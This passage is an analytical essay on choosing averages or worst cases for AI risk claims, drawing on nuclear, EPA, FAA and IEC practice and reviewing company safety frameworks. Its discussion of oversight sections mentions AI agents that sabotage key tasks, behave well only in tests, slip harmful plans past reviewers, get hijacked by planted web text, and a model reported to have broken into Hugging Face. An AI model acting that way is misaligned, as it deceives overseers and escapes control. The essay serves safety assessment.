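A sum over paths is too low if it leaves out a path that nobody thought of, or if analysts treat connected failures as independent. In 2011, one tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors. The single-failure criterion doesn't cover so many losses at once, and analysts using a probabilistic model would have found the danger only if they had included a wave that high and judged it likely enough to matter.

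The yearly total is also an average over the plant's condition. On a day when one of two pumps is out for repair, the risk of an accident may be much higher than average, as it is for the aircraft with the hidden fault. US plants must therefore assess the risk before taking equipment out of service for maintenance.

### The most exposed person

Routine pollution poses a different problem for regulators because it harms some people more than others. Suppose a plant releases a little radioactive material into a river used by 100,000 people, and 50 of them eat fish from it every day. The average dose could be tiny while those 50 receive far more.

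The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, assesses public exposure using a "representative person", often hypothetical, whose dose is typical of the more highly exposed people. Assessors might assume that this person eats a lot of local fish, but they shouldn't also assume that the person drinks the most local milk and lives nearest the site fence if nobody does all three. They add up the person's dose over a year and compare it with a limit, usually 1 millisievert for members of the public. The rule comes close to a worst case over people, but it lets a low-dose week offset a high-dose one within the year.

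When assessors calculate a whole distribution of doses, the Commission advises choosing the representative person so that a randomly chosen member of the population has less than about a 5% chance of a higher dose. Like any quantile, this threshold can leave many people above it, up to about 50,000 in a city of a million. The Commission therefore also advises looking more closely if a few tens of people or more could exceed the relevant limit.

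For cancer-causing air pollutants, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses maximum individual risk. It imagines someone who breathes the air at the most polluted place near a factory for 70 years:

lifetime risk = average concentration at that place × cancer risk per unit of concentration

Since 1989, the EPA has generally treated a risk above about 100 in a million as unacceptable. It then considers whether further controls are worthwhile, aiming to keep as many people as possible below one in a million.

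The location is a worst case, but the rest of the calculation averages over time and over the chance of getting cancer. A short, intense leak barely changes a 70-year average, so the EPA checks short-term effects separately. Maximum individual risk also doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. Suppose one factory exposes ten people to a cancer risk of 100 in a million, and another exposes a million people to a risk of one in a million. The expected number of cancers is 0.001 for the first factory and one for the second. The second factory is therefore expected to cause 1,000 times as many cancers, even though its maximum individual risk is 100 times lower. The EPA considers both measures.

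Choosing between averages and worst cases is partly a question of values. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West trace this idea to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr described an individual value system in which each further day of disability is worse than the one before, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. He thought that democracies use a mixture of individual and societal values, and that experts should supply the numbers and leave the choice of limit to public institutions.

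### Failure per demand and failure per hour

Some safety equipment, such as an emergency valve in a chemical plant, may have to act only once a decade. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, limits the probability of failure on demand for such equipment. For equipment that works continuously, or that has to respond more than about once a year, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

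For a single valve with a low rate λ of hidden failures, tested and repaired at intervals of length T, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

λ · T / 2

The formula divides by two because the chance of a hidden fault rises from zero just after a test to about λ · T just before the next, averaging about half that. If the valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years and is tested yearly, it has a 0.5% chance of failing when needed. With one emergency every ten years, it would fail to prevent an accident about once in 2,000 years.

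The same calculation gives the wrong answer for equipment in constant use. If emergencies came every day, multiplying 365 by 0.5% would predict almost two accidents a year from a valve that fails once a century. But the first emergency after each failure would cause an accident and reveal the fault, so accidents would happen about once a century. When emergencies are that frequent, the failure rate is the right measure, and yearly tests hardly help.

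The standard's highest safety level allows protective equipment to fail on between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 demands. For continuous use, it allows between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. As in aviation, meeting these probabilities isn't enough. The standard also requires a minimum amount of backup hardware for many designs and sets requirements for how software is developed.

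### What carries over to AI

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI models used in weapons and critical infrastructure should meet the risk limits that already apply there. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Slotkin defends robotaxis on the grounds that they could save lives, which relies on a comparison with average human performance. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to replace human drivers, but it wouldn't help set a risk limit for a system that controls a reactor.

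The unpredictability that Khlaaf and Myers West emphasize also makes the old limits hard to apply. An aircraft manufacturer can calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure because engineers know how and how often pumps and wires fail. Nobody has such figures for language model failures. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) raises a broader objection, that accidents in software-heavy systems often happen even though every part works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines. Adding up component failure rates would not have accounted for that accident.

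Development assurance doesn't transfer easily to language models either. In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "never recommend more than the maximum dose" to a line of code. A language model has no such line, only billions of weights that affect everything it does.

The first step of the aviation method needs none of this knowledge. Engineers identify what a system does for the aircraft, then ask what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts dangerous changes in wind. Its software may be complicated, but its possible failures are false alarms, misleading information and no warning. A developer could do the same for an AI system that checks prescriptions. It would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which people use in ways the developer never considered.

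The no-single-failure condition transfers best to AI because it doesn't require estimating a probability. A developer can assume that the model takes the most harmful action its permissions allow, then check whether something else would prevent a catastrophe. A second copy of the model wouldn't count as a separate safeguard under the FAA's definition, because nobody could show that the two copies fail independently. The rules on hidden faults are also useful. A monitor that fails unnoticed leaves every later conversation unprotected, so the developer should test it at fixed intervals with inputs it ought to catch.

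These rules also assume the design stays the same. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, it must at least check whether the old safety assessment still holds. This is manageable for a new pump, because drawings show how it connects to the rest of the aircraft. But retraining a language model can change its answer to almost any prompt, so much of the old evidence may no longer apply.

The hardest difference to overcome is that AI systems have attackers. The FAA's method excludes sabotage from the external events it covers, and the aviation industry has separate security standards. Rabanser and colleagues, who based their reliability measures for AI agents on aviation and nuclear practice, also exclude deliberate attacks. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent, and an attacker can search for an input that defeats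 both.

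## Choosing the combination that fits a deployment risk

Which pump fails on an aircraft usually depends on wear and chance, but an attacker can choose the prompt an AI model receives. A summary rule that suits the pump can therefore be badly misleading for the model. Four questions, asked separately about each axis, help to choose the right rule.

### Four questions

The right statistic depends on who or what selects the cases. If chance does, the mean describes what will happen. If an attacker does, the relevant figure is the maximum over everything the attacker can reach with the time and tries available. The system itself can also select cases. The model that Williams and colleagues trained picked out the 2% of simulated users who would reward bad advice, and a model that recognizes tests could behave well only during them.

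Random checks are much weaker when the system selects where it fails. Suppose a developer audits a random 100 of an agent's 10,000 tasks. If the agent makes mistakes at random on 1% of tasks, the audit has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the agent sabotages only the most important task, the audit has a 1% chance of finding it. In that case, the developer should treat the agent as an adversary, even if nobody outside is attacking.

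The mean failure rate depends on how often users ask each kind of question, which a deployer may not know. A shop with a year of customer logs knows roughly what people ask, but a company entering a new country doesn't. That company can still calculate the mean for each plausible mix of questions and use the highest. For example, if a model fails on 10% of medical questions and 0.1% of cooking questions, and medical questions could make up anywhere from 1% to 30% of requests, the mean failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.1%. The cautious figure to publish is 3.1%.

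The right measure depends on whether the harms add up and can be corrected, or whether a single one can be irreversible. Two hundred wrong refunds are about 200 times as bad as one, and the company can correct them, so the expected number is a good summary. Nobody can recall a working weapon design once it has leaked, so the relevant measure there is the chance of at least one failure over the whole deployment.

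If the harms fall repeatedly on the same people, the developer should first average within each person, then look at the worst group or the tail across people.

### Low stakes and high stakes

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano addresses the question about irreversible harm by defining low-stakes situations in *Low-stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, and only the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system is important.

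Average performance is enough in such a situation because the developer can train on the cases that come up instead of predicting the difficult ones. When a shop launches a new product, its bot may answer questions about it badly for a week, but this does little harm, and retraining then fixes the problem.

The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value, k the number of decisions before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to lose no more, compared with a well-aligned one, than an amount on the order of

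ρ · k · √T

Suppose a wrong decision costs at most $10, retraining takes 100 decisions to catch up, and the bot makes a million decisions. Ignoring constants, the total loss is at most $10 × 100 × √1,000,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the limit falls to 10 cents per decision, because the limit on total loss grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. But if one decision could cost $1 billion, the limit for the first million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too high to offer any protection.

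The standard proof of such a bound covers only problems shaped like a single bowl, where every step downhill leads towards the best solution. Neural networks aren't like that, and Christiano argues only informally that a similar bound should hold for them. The argument also assumes that training rewards the right thing. When users give harmful advice high ratings, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments, more retraining makes the problem worse.

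Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there if people didn't understand what the pieces added up to.

In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do irreparable harm before the model can be retrained. Christiano calls this half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and admits that it is harder to define. Testers may be unable to produce the dangerous input, for example if a model misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a puzzle that nobody has solved. Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano also proposed, lets testers succeed by describing such an input without producing it.

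Developers can also lower the stakes of a deployment. Backups, spending limits and human approval reduce ρ, while faster monitoring reduces k. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Even with an alert after 30 minutes, an agent that takes ten actions a minute could take 300 actions first.

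### Reasons for assuming the worst

AI safety researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will. They have several reasons for this, and not all of them support a worst-case safety claim.

The most direct reason to use a worst case instead of an average is that someone or something is optimizing against the system. If ten people check an AI's plans and the AI is trying to get a harmful one past them, it will look for a plan that fools all ten, so it doesn't help that only a tiny fraction of possible plans would.

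A different argument is that most of the possible outcomes of training are bad. Some researchers think that training could produce many more models that only appear aligned than models that really are. Because training doesn't search for a bad model as an adversary would, this risk is better measured by the probability of getting one than by the worst case. If half of the possible models were fine, and training were equally likely to produce any of them, the developer would have an even chance of getting a fine one.

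Cryptographers design for the worst case, an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though most people don't face one. They do this because a method that works in the worst case also works in every easier one.

When a system can fail in many unlikely ways, it is right to combine the risks. If 100 independent failures each have a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 39%. Taking the worst case over the list would give 0.5%, which is far too low.

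Another reason concerns where to direct research. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as safety research progresses, a little extra work helps most when the chance is near 50%, and about 25 times less when it is near 1% or 99%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for worlds worse than expected, and a pessimist should prepare for better ones. This may be good advice for choosing a project, but it doesn't tell a developer how to summarize test results.

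These distinctions affect how seriously to take the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. The objection is weak when there is an adversary, because the adversary will look for far-fetched scenarios. But it directly challenges an argument that most outcomes are bad, because that argument depends on how likely the scenarios are.

Critics of worst-case thinking reply that the standard is often impossible to meet. No learning method predicts well in every conceivable world, and some researchers doubt that current techniques can make a language model withstand even a fairly limited attacker without making it less accurate. Any system that is acceptable in its worst case is also acceptable on average, so the worst-case standard is always at least as hard to meet as the average-case one. Yet it can't help anyone choose between systems if every available system fails completely on some input.

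Regret may be a better target, because it compares the system with what was achievable. If an enemy controls the weather, no forecaster can be sure of being right more than about half the time. But a forecaster can follow one of ten experts each day, chosen at random with more weight on those with good records. With suitable weights, this forecaster will make on average at most about 34 more mistakes over 1,000 days than the best of the ten, whatever the weather, provided the enemy fixes each day's weather before that day's random choice. The guarantee has the same √T form as Christiano's bound, and it is useful only if at least one of the experts is good.

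The critics point out that a worst case is always taken over something specific, such as inputs or users. A developer can therefore choose a rule for each axis, for example by assuming the worst about inputs and relying on ordinary statistics for the rest.

### The case for counting expected harm

A maximum ignores both probability and benefit. Suppose two versions of a symptom checker each answer a million questions a year. One gives fatally wrong advice once, and the other does so 1,000 times. Their worst cases are identical, since each includes a death. Switching both off would give a better worst case than either, but only if nobody counts the people who would have died without the advice. If the better version also gets 300 people to hospital in time to save their lives, switching it off costs 299 lives a year. Expected-value accounting includes all of this:

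net benefit = Σ p(x) · [benefit(x) − harm(x)]

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, partly follows this approach. Anthropic commits to explaining in regular reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account of the report, Anthropic divides the main risk among three kinds of misalignment: those it has already seen, unknown ones that would show up in a wide range of situations, and unknown ones that would show up only in particular contexts. For each, it multiplies, roughly, the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do and the chance that nobody stops it in time.

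Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if severe misalignment were widespread and unknown. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from its estimate that such misalignment is very unlikely. That estimate relies heavily on the claim that current models couldn't hide the misalignment, because if they could, finding no evidence of it would prove little.

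Expected-harm accounting is weak for rare catastrophes because it depends on probabilities that nobody can measure directly, and any error in the probability changes the expected harm by the same factor. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing ten million people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected toll is 10,000. A rule that assumes the failure will happen, like the FAA's no-single-failure condition, doesn't need the estimate.

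Irreversible harm also weakens one of the arguments in the report. For most reversible threats, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, and that catching one would be enough to respond. If monitors catch each attempt half the time, independently, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. If the first attempt does permanent damage, they have only a 50% chance of catching it. Anthropic discusses irreversible threats separately and judges that its safeguards would probably stop those too.

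Expected harm also depends on what the deployment is compared with. Suppose five companies offer models with the same weak safeguard, and an attacker needs access to only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no marginal risk, because withdrawing it would change nothing, even though the five models together do create risk. Anthropic says that it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any risk report in which the marginal argument plays a major role.

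For most products, the sensible compromise is to maximize expected net benefit within fixed limits on irreversible harm and on harm to any one group. The limits cover cases where the probabilities are least reliable or where the same people repeatedly bear the harm, and the average covers the rest.

### Six deployments

The rules below follow from the four questions. Each row is about one finished model, so the seeds column refers to sampling seeds, and a developer who retrains the model needs new evidence.

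| Deployment | Inputs | Users | Environments | Seeds | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service bot | Mean over real requests | Worst group, such as speakers of one language | Mean over the shops that use it | Mean | Expected errors per month |
| Emotional-support companion | Worst kind of crisis message | Tail average over users | Worst app or setting on offer | Worst of several answers | Chance of at least one failure over a person's months of use |
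| Weapons-related misuse | Worst prompt a skilled team can find | Most dangerous user covered by the claim | Worst route to the model, including theft | At least one success in all the attacker's tries | Chance of at least one catastrophe while the model is available |
| Agent reading untrusted web pages | Mean over users' requests, worst case over planted text | Users who give it the most access | Worst action its permissions allow | At least one success in all the attacker's tries | Expected hijackings, and the chance of many at once |
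| Self-driving car | Mean over requested trips | Worst group of road users, such as children on foot | Mean over miles, with a limit for each clear-cut situation | Mean | Expected injuries per million miles, and the chance of a fleet-wide fault |
| Autonomous research agent | Worst task it could sabotage | Worst insider | Highest level of access it gets | At least one sabotage in any run | Chance of at least one irreversible act in the whole deployment |

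A wrong choice can make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is.

| Deployment | Main reason for the rules | Misleading number | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service bot | Chance picks most cases, and refunds repair most errors | 100% failure on the worst prompt | Total errors cost $4,000 a month |
| Emotional-support companion | Severe harm falls on a few people | 0.01% of messages | A 95% chance of failing one person in crisis |
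| Weapons-related misuse | An attacker picks the case, and one success may be irreversible | 0.01% of test prompts | One prompt that works every time |
| Agent reading untrusted web pages | An attacker writes the page, and many agents read it | 0.001% of web pages | 25,000 hijackings from one page |
| Self-driving car | Chance picks most cases, but some hazards are known in advance | 82% fewer injury crashes | Repeated illegal passing of school buses |
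| Autonomous research agent | The system may pick the moment, and one act may be irreversible | Under 0.1% of runs | An agent that behaves well only in tests |

These numbers are invented, except the self-driving car's. The customer-service bot has 100,000 conversations a month and wrongly refunds $20 in 0.2% of them. A tester who searches long enough will find a prompt that fools it every time, but limiting refunds is a better response than scrapping the bot. If that prompt spreads among customers, the cases are no longer random, and the developer needs to apply the rules for attackers.

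The companion fails on 0.01% of messages overall but on 0.1% of those from someone in crisis. Such a person might send 50 messages a day for two months, or 3,000 in total. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 95%. The overall per-message rate doesn't show this risk because people in crisis send such a small share of the messages.

In the web example, one page in 100,000 contains text that hijacks the agent half the time. The risk looks negligible in a random sample of pages. But if an attacker gets 50,000 agents to open that page, about 25,000 of them will be hijacked.

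For the research agent, the developer has run 3,000 tests without a failure and applied the rule of three. The calculation is correct if the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real work. If the agent can tell the two apart, it could pass all 3,000 tests and still be certain to commit sabotage in real work.

The hardest worst case to define is the most dangerous user for weapons-related misuse, because it depends on which users are counted. Probably no useful model could pass if they include every government's weapons programme, but almost any model could if they include only curious teenagers. Developers have to state which users they count, and their published thresholds are the place to do it.

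### What company and EU thresholds cover

For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says developers should show that individuals and relatively small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard limits which users are considered, excluding large state programmes, but it covers both ordinary use of the products and theft of the model.

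But Anthropic doesn't define "significantly". Suppose there are 10,000 such teams, and a model raises each team's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million. Each team's risk doubles but is still tiny, and the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.01 to 0.02 a year. Whether that counts as significant depends on whether one considers the ratio, the added risk from one team, or the added risk from all of them.

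Under Anthropic's standard for jailbreaks, safeguards should be difficult to get around "reliably" and "sustainably". The standard isn't a maximum over tries, because an occasional success wouldn't violate it. It fits a threat in which the attacker needs extended help, but fits less well when a single answer is enough.

One of Anthropic's goals did define the set for a worst-case search. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company wanted an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them through its bug bounty programme, combined. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters from April to September. This comparison is much more informative than a claim of "extensive red-teaming", but it doesn't cover what a better-funded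 attacker could find.

The wording is stricter for AI that can automate large amounts of research. Developers of such AI should show that "no user or team of users", even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, so the standard concerns the worst case over users. It also covers the company's own insiders, up to the chief executive. For sabotage by the AI itself, the concern is an irreversible and substantial increase in the odds of a later global catastrophe.

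Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly a rate over time. Anthropic considers it met if AI is plausibly the reason that progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. If models normally became nine times better in a year by some measure of effective scale, doubling would mean 81 times. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports two statements that Anthropic made about this threshold in November. Anthropic first said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. A day later, it said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. They have different estimands, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research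 is heading.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and it requires such safeguards for a "Critical" model during development too. The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is "Critical" for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human direction. "With the right tools" makes this close to a maximum over environments, and "many" means that one lucky success isn't enough. Other companies also test for the most a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, lists the intention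 not to underestimate a model's full capabilities among the features these policies share.

The rule for safeguards is much vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an AI safety forum, complains that the required level of assurance is very unclear. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could refer to the average user, the best attacker or the whole period of deployment. OpenAI may clarify this, since it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

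The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to an expected-harm approach. A model reaches its thresholds for weapons and hacking if it gives people enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines probability with severity, but the framework gives no figure for how much additional harm is too much, or over what period.

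The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, in effect requires the companies that sign it to have a summary rule, such as an average or a worst case, but lets them choose which one. They must define their own levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and include a safety margin. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though the estimates can be qualitative. Their safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaking.

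Under California's AI transparency law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The threshold therefore applies to the worst episode, not the total. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week for two years would not reach it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the California and EU rules. The *Framework* acknowledges that the definitions of catastrophic risk it uses may differ from OpenAI's own.

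The FAA sets a tolerable probability per flight hour, but none of these documents sets one per year or per use. There is good reason for caution, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a precise limit that nobody can measure would create false confidence. But a company can say whose risk it means, over what period and against which attacker, even when it can't give a probability.

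### A template for a complete claim

All of this fits into one long sentence:

*From [start] to [end], [this model version, or any model from this training recipe], used by [people] for [requests] in [settings], will cause [harm, as judged by whom] in at most [number] of [unit], taking the [summary rule] over [each axis, in order], against [no attacker, or one with a stated skill and number of tries], with [confidence] based on [evidence].*

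The invented claim was "the assistant gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of conversations". With the gaps filled in, it might become:

*From January to June, version 2.1 of the assistant, used by adults for everyday questions in the company's English-language app without tools, will give an answer that the company's judge model rates as harmful in at most 0.12% of conversations, taking the mean over requests, users, sampling seeds and episodes, against no attacker, with 95% confidence based on 100 failures in a random sample of 100,000 conversations from the same app in December.*

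The limit is 0.12% instead of 0.1% because of sampling error, and it holds only if people use the app the same way after December. If they have ten million conversations in those six months, the claim allows 12,000 harmful ones, and all of them could come from the same few people or the same phrasing. To rule that out, the developer would have to replace the mean over users or the mean over requests with a maximum, and then collect evidence for the new claim.
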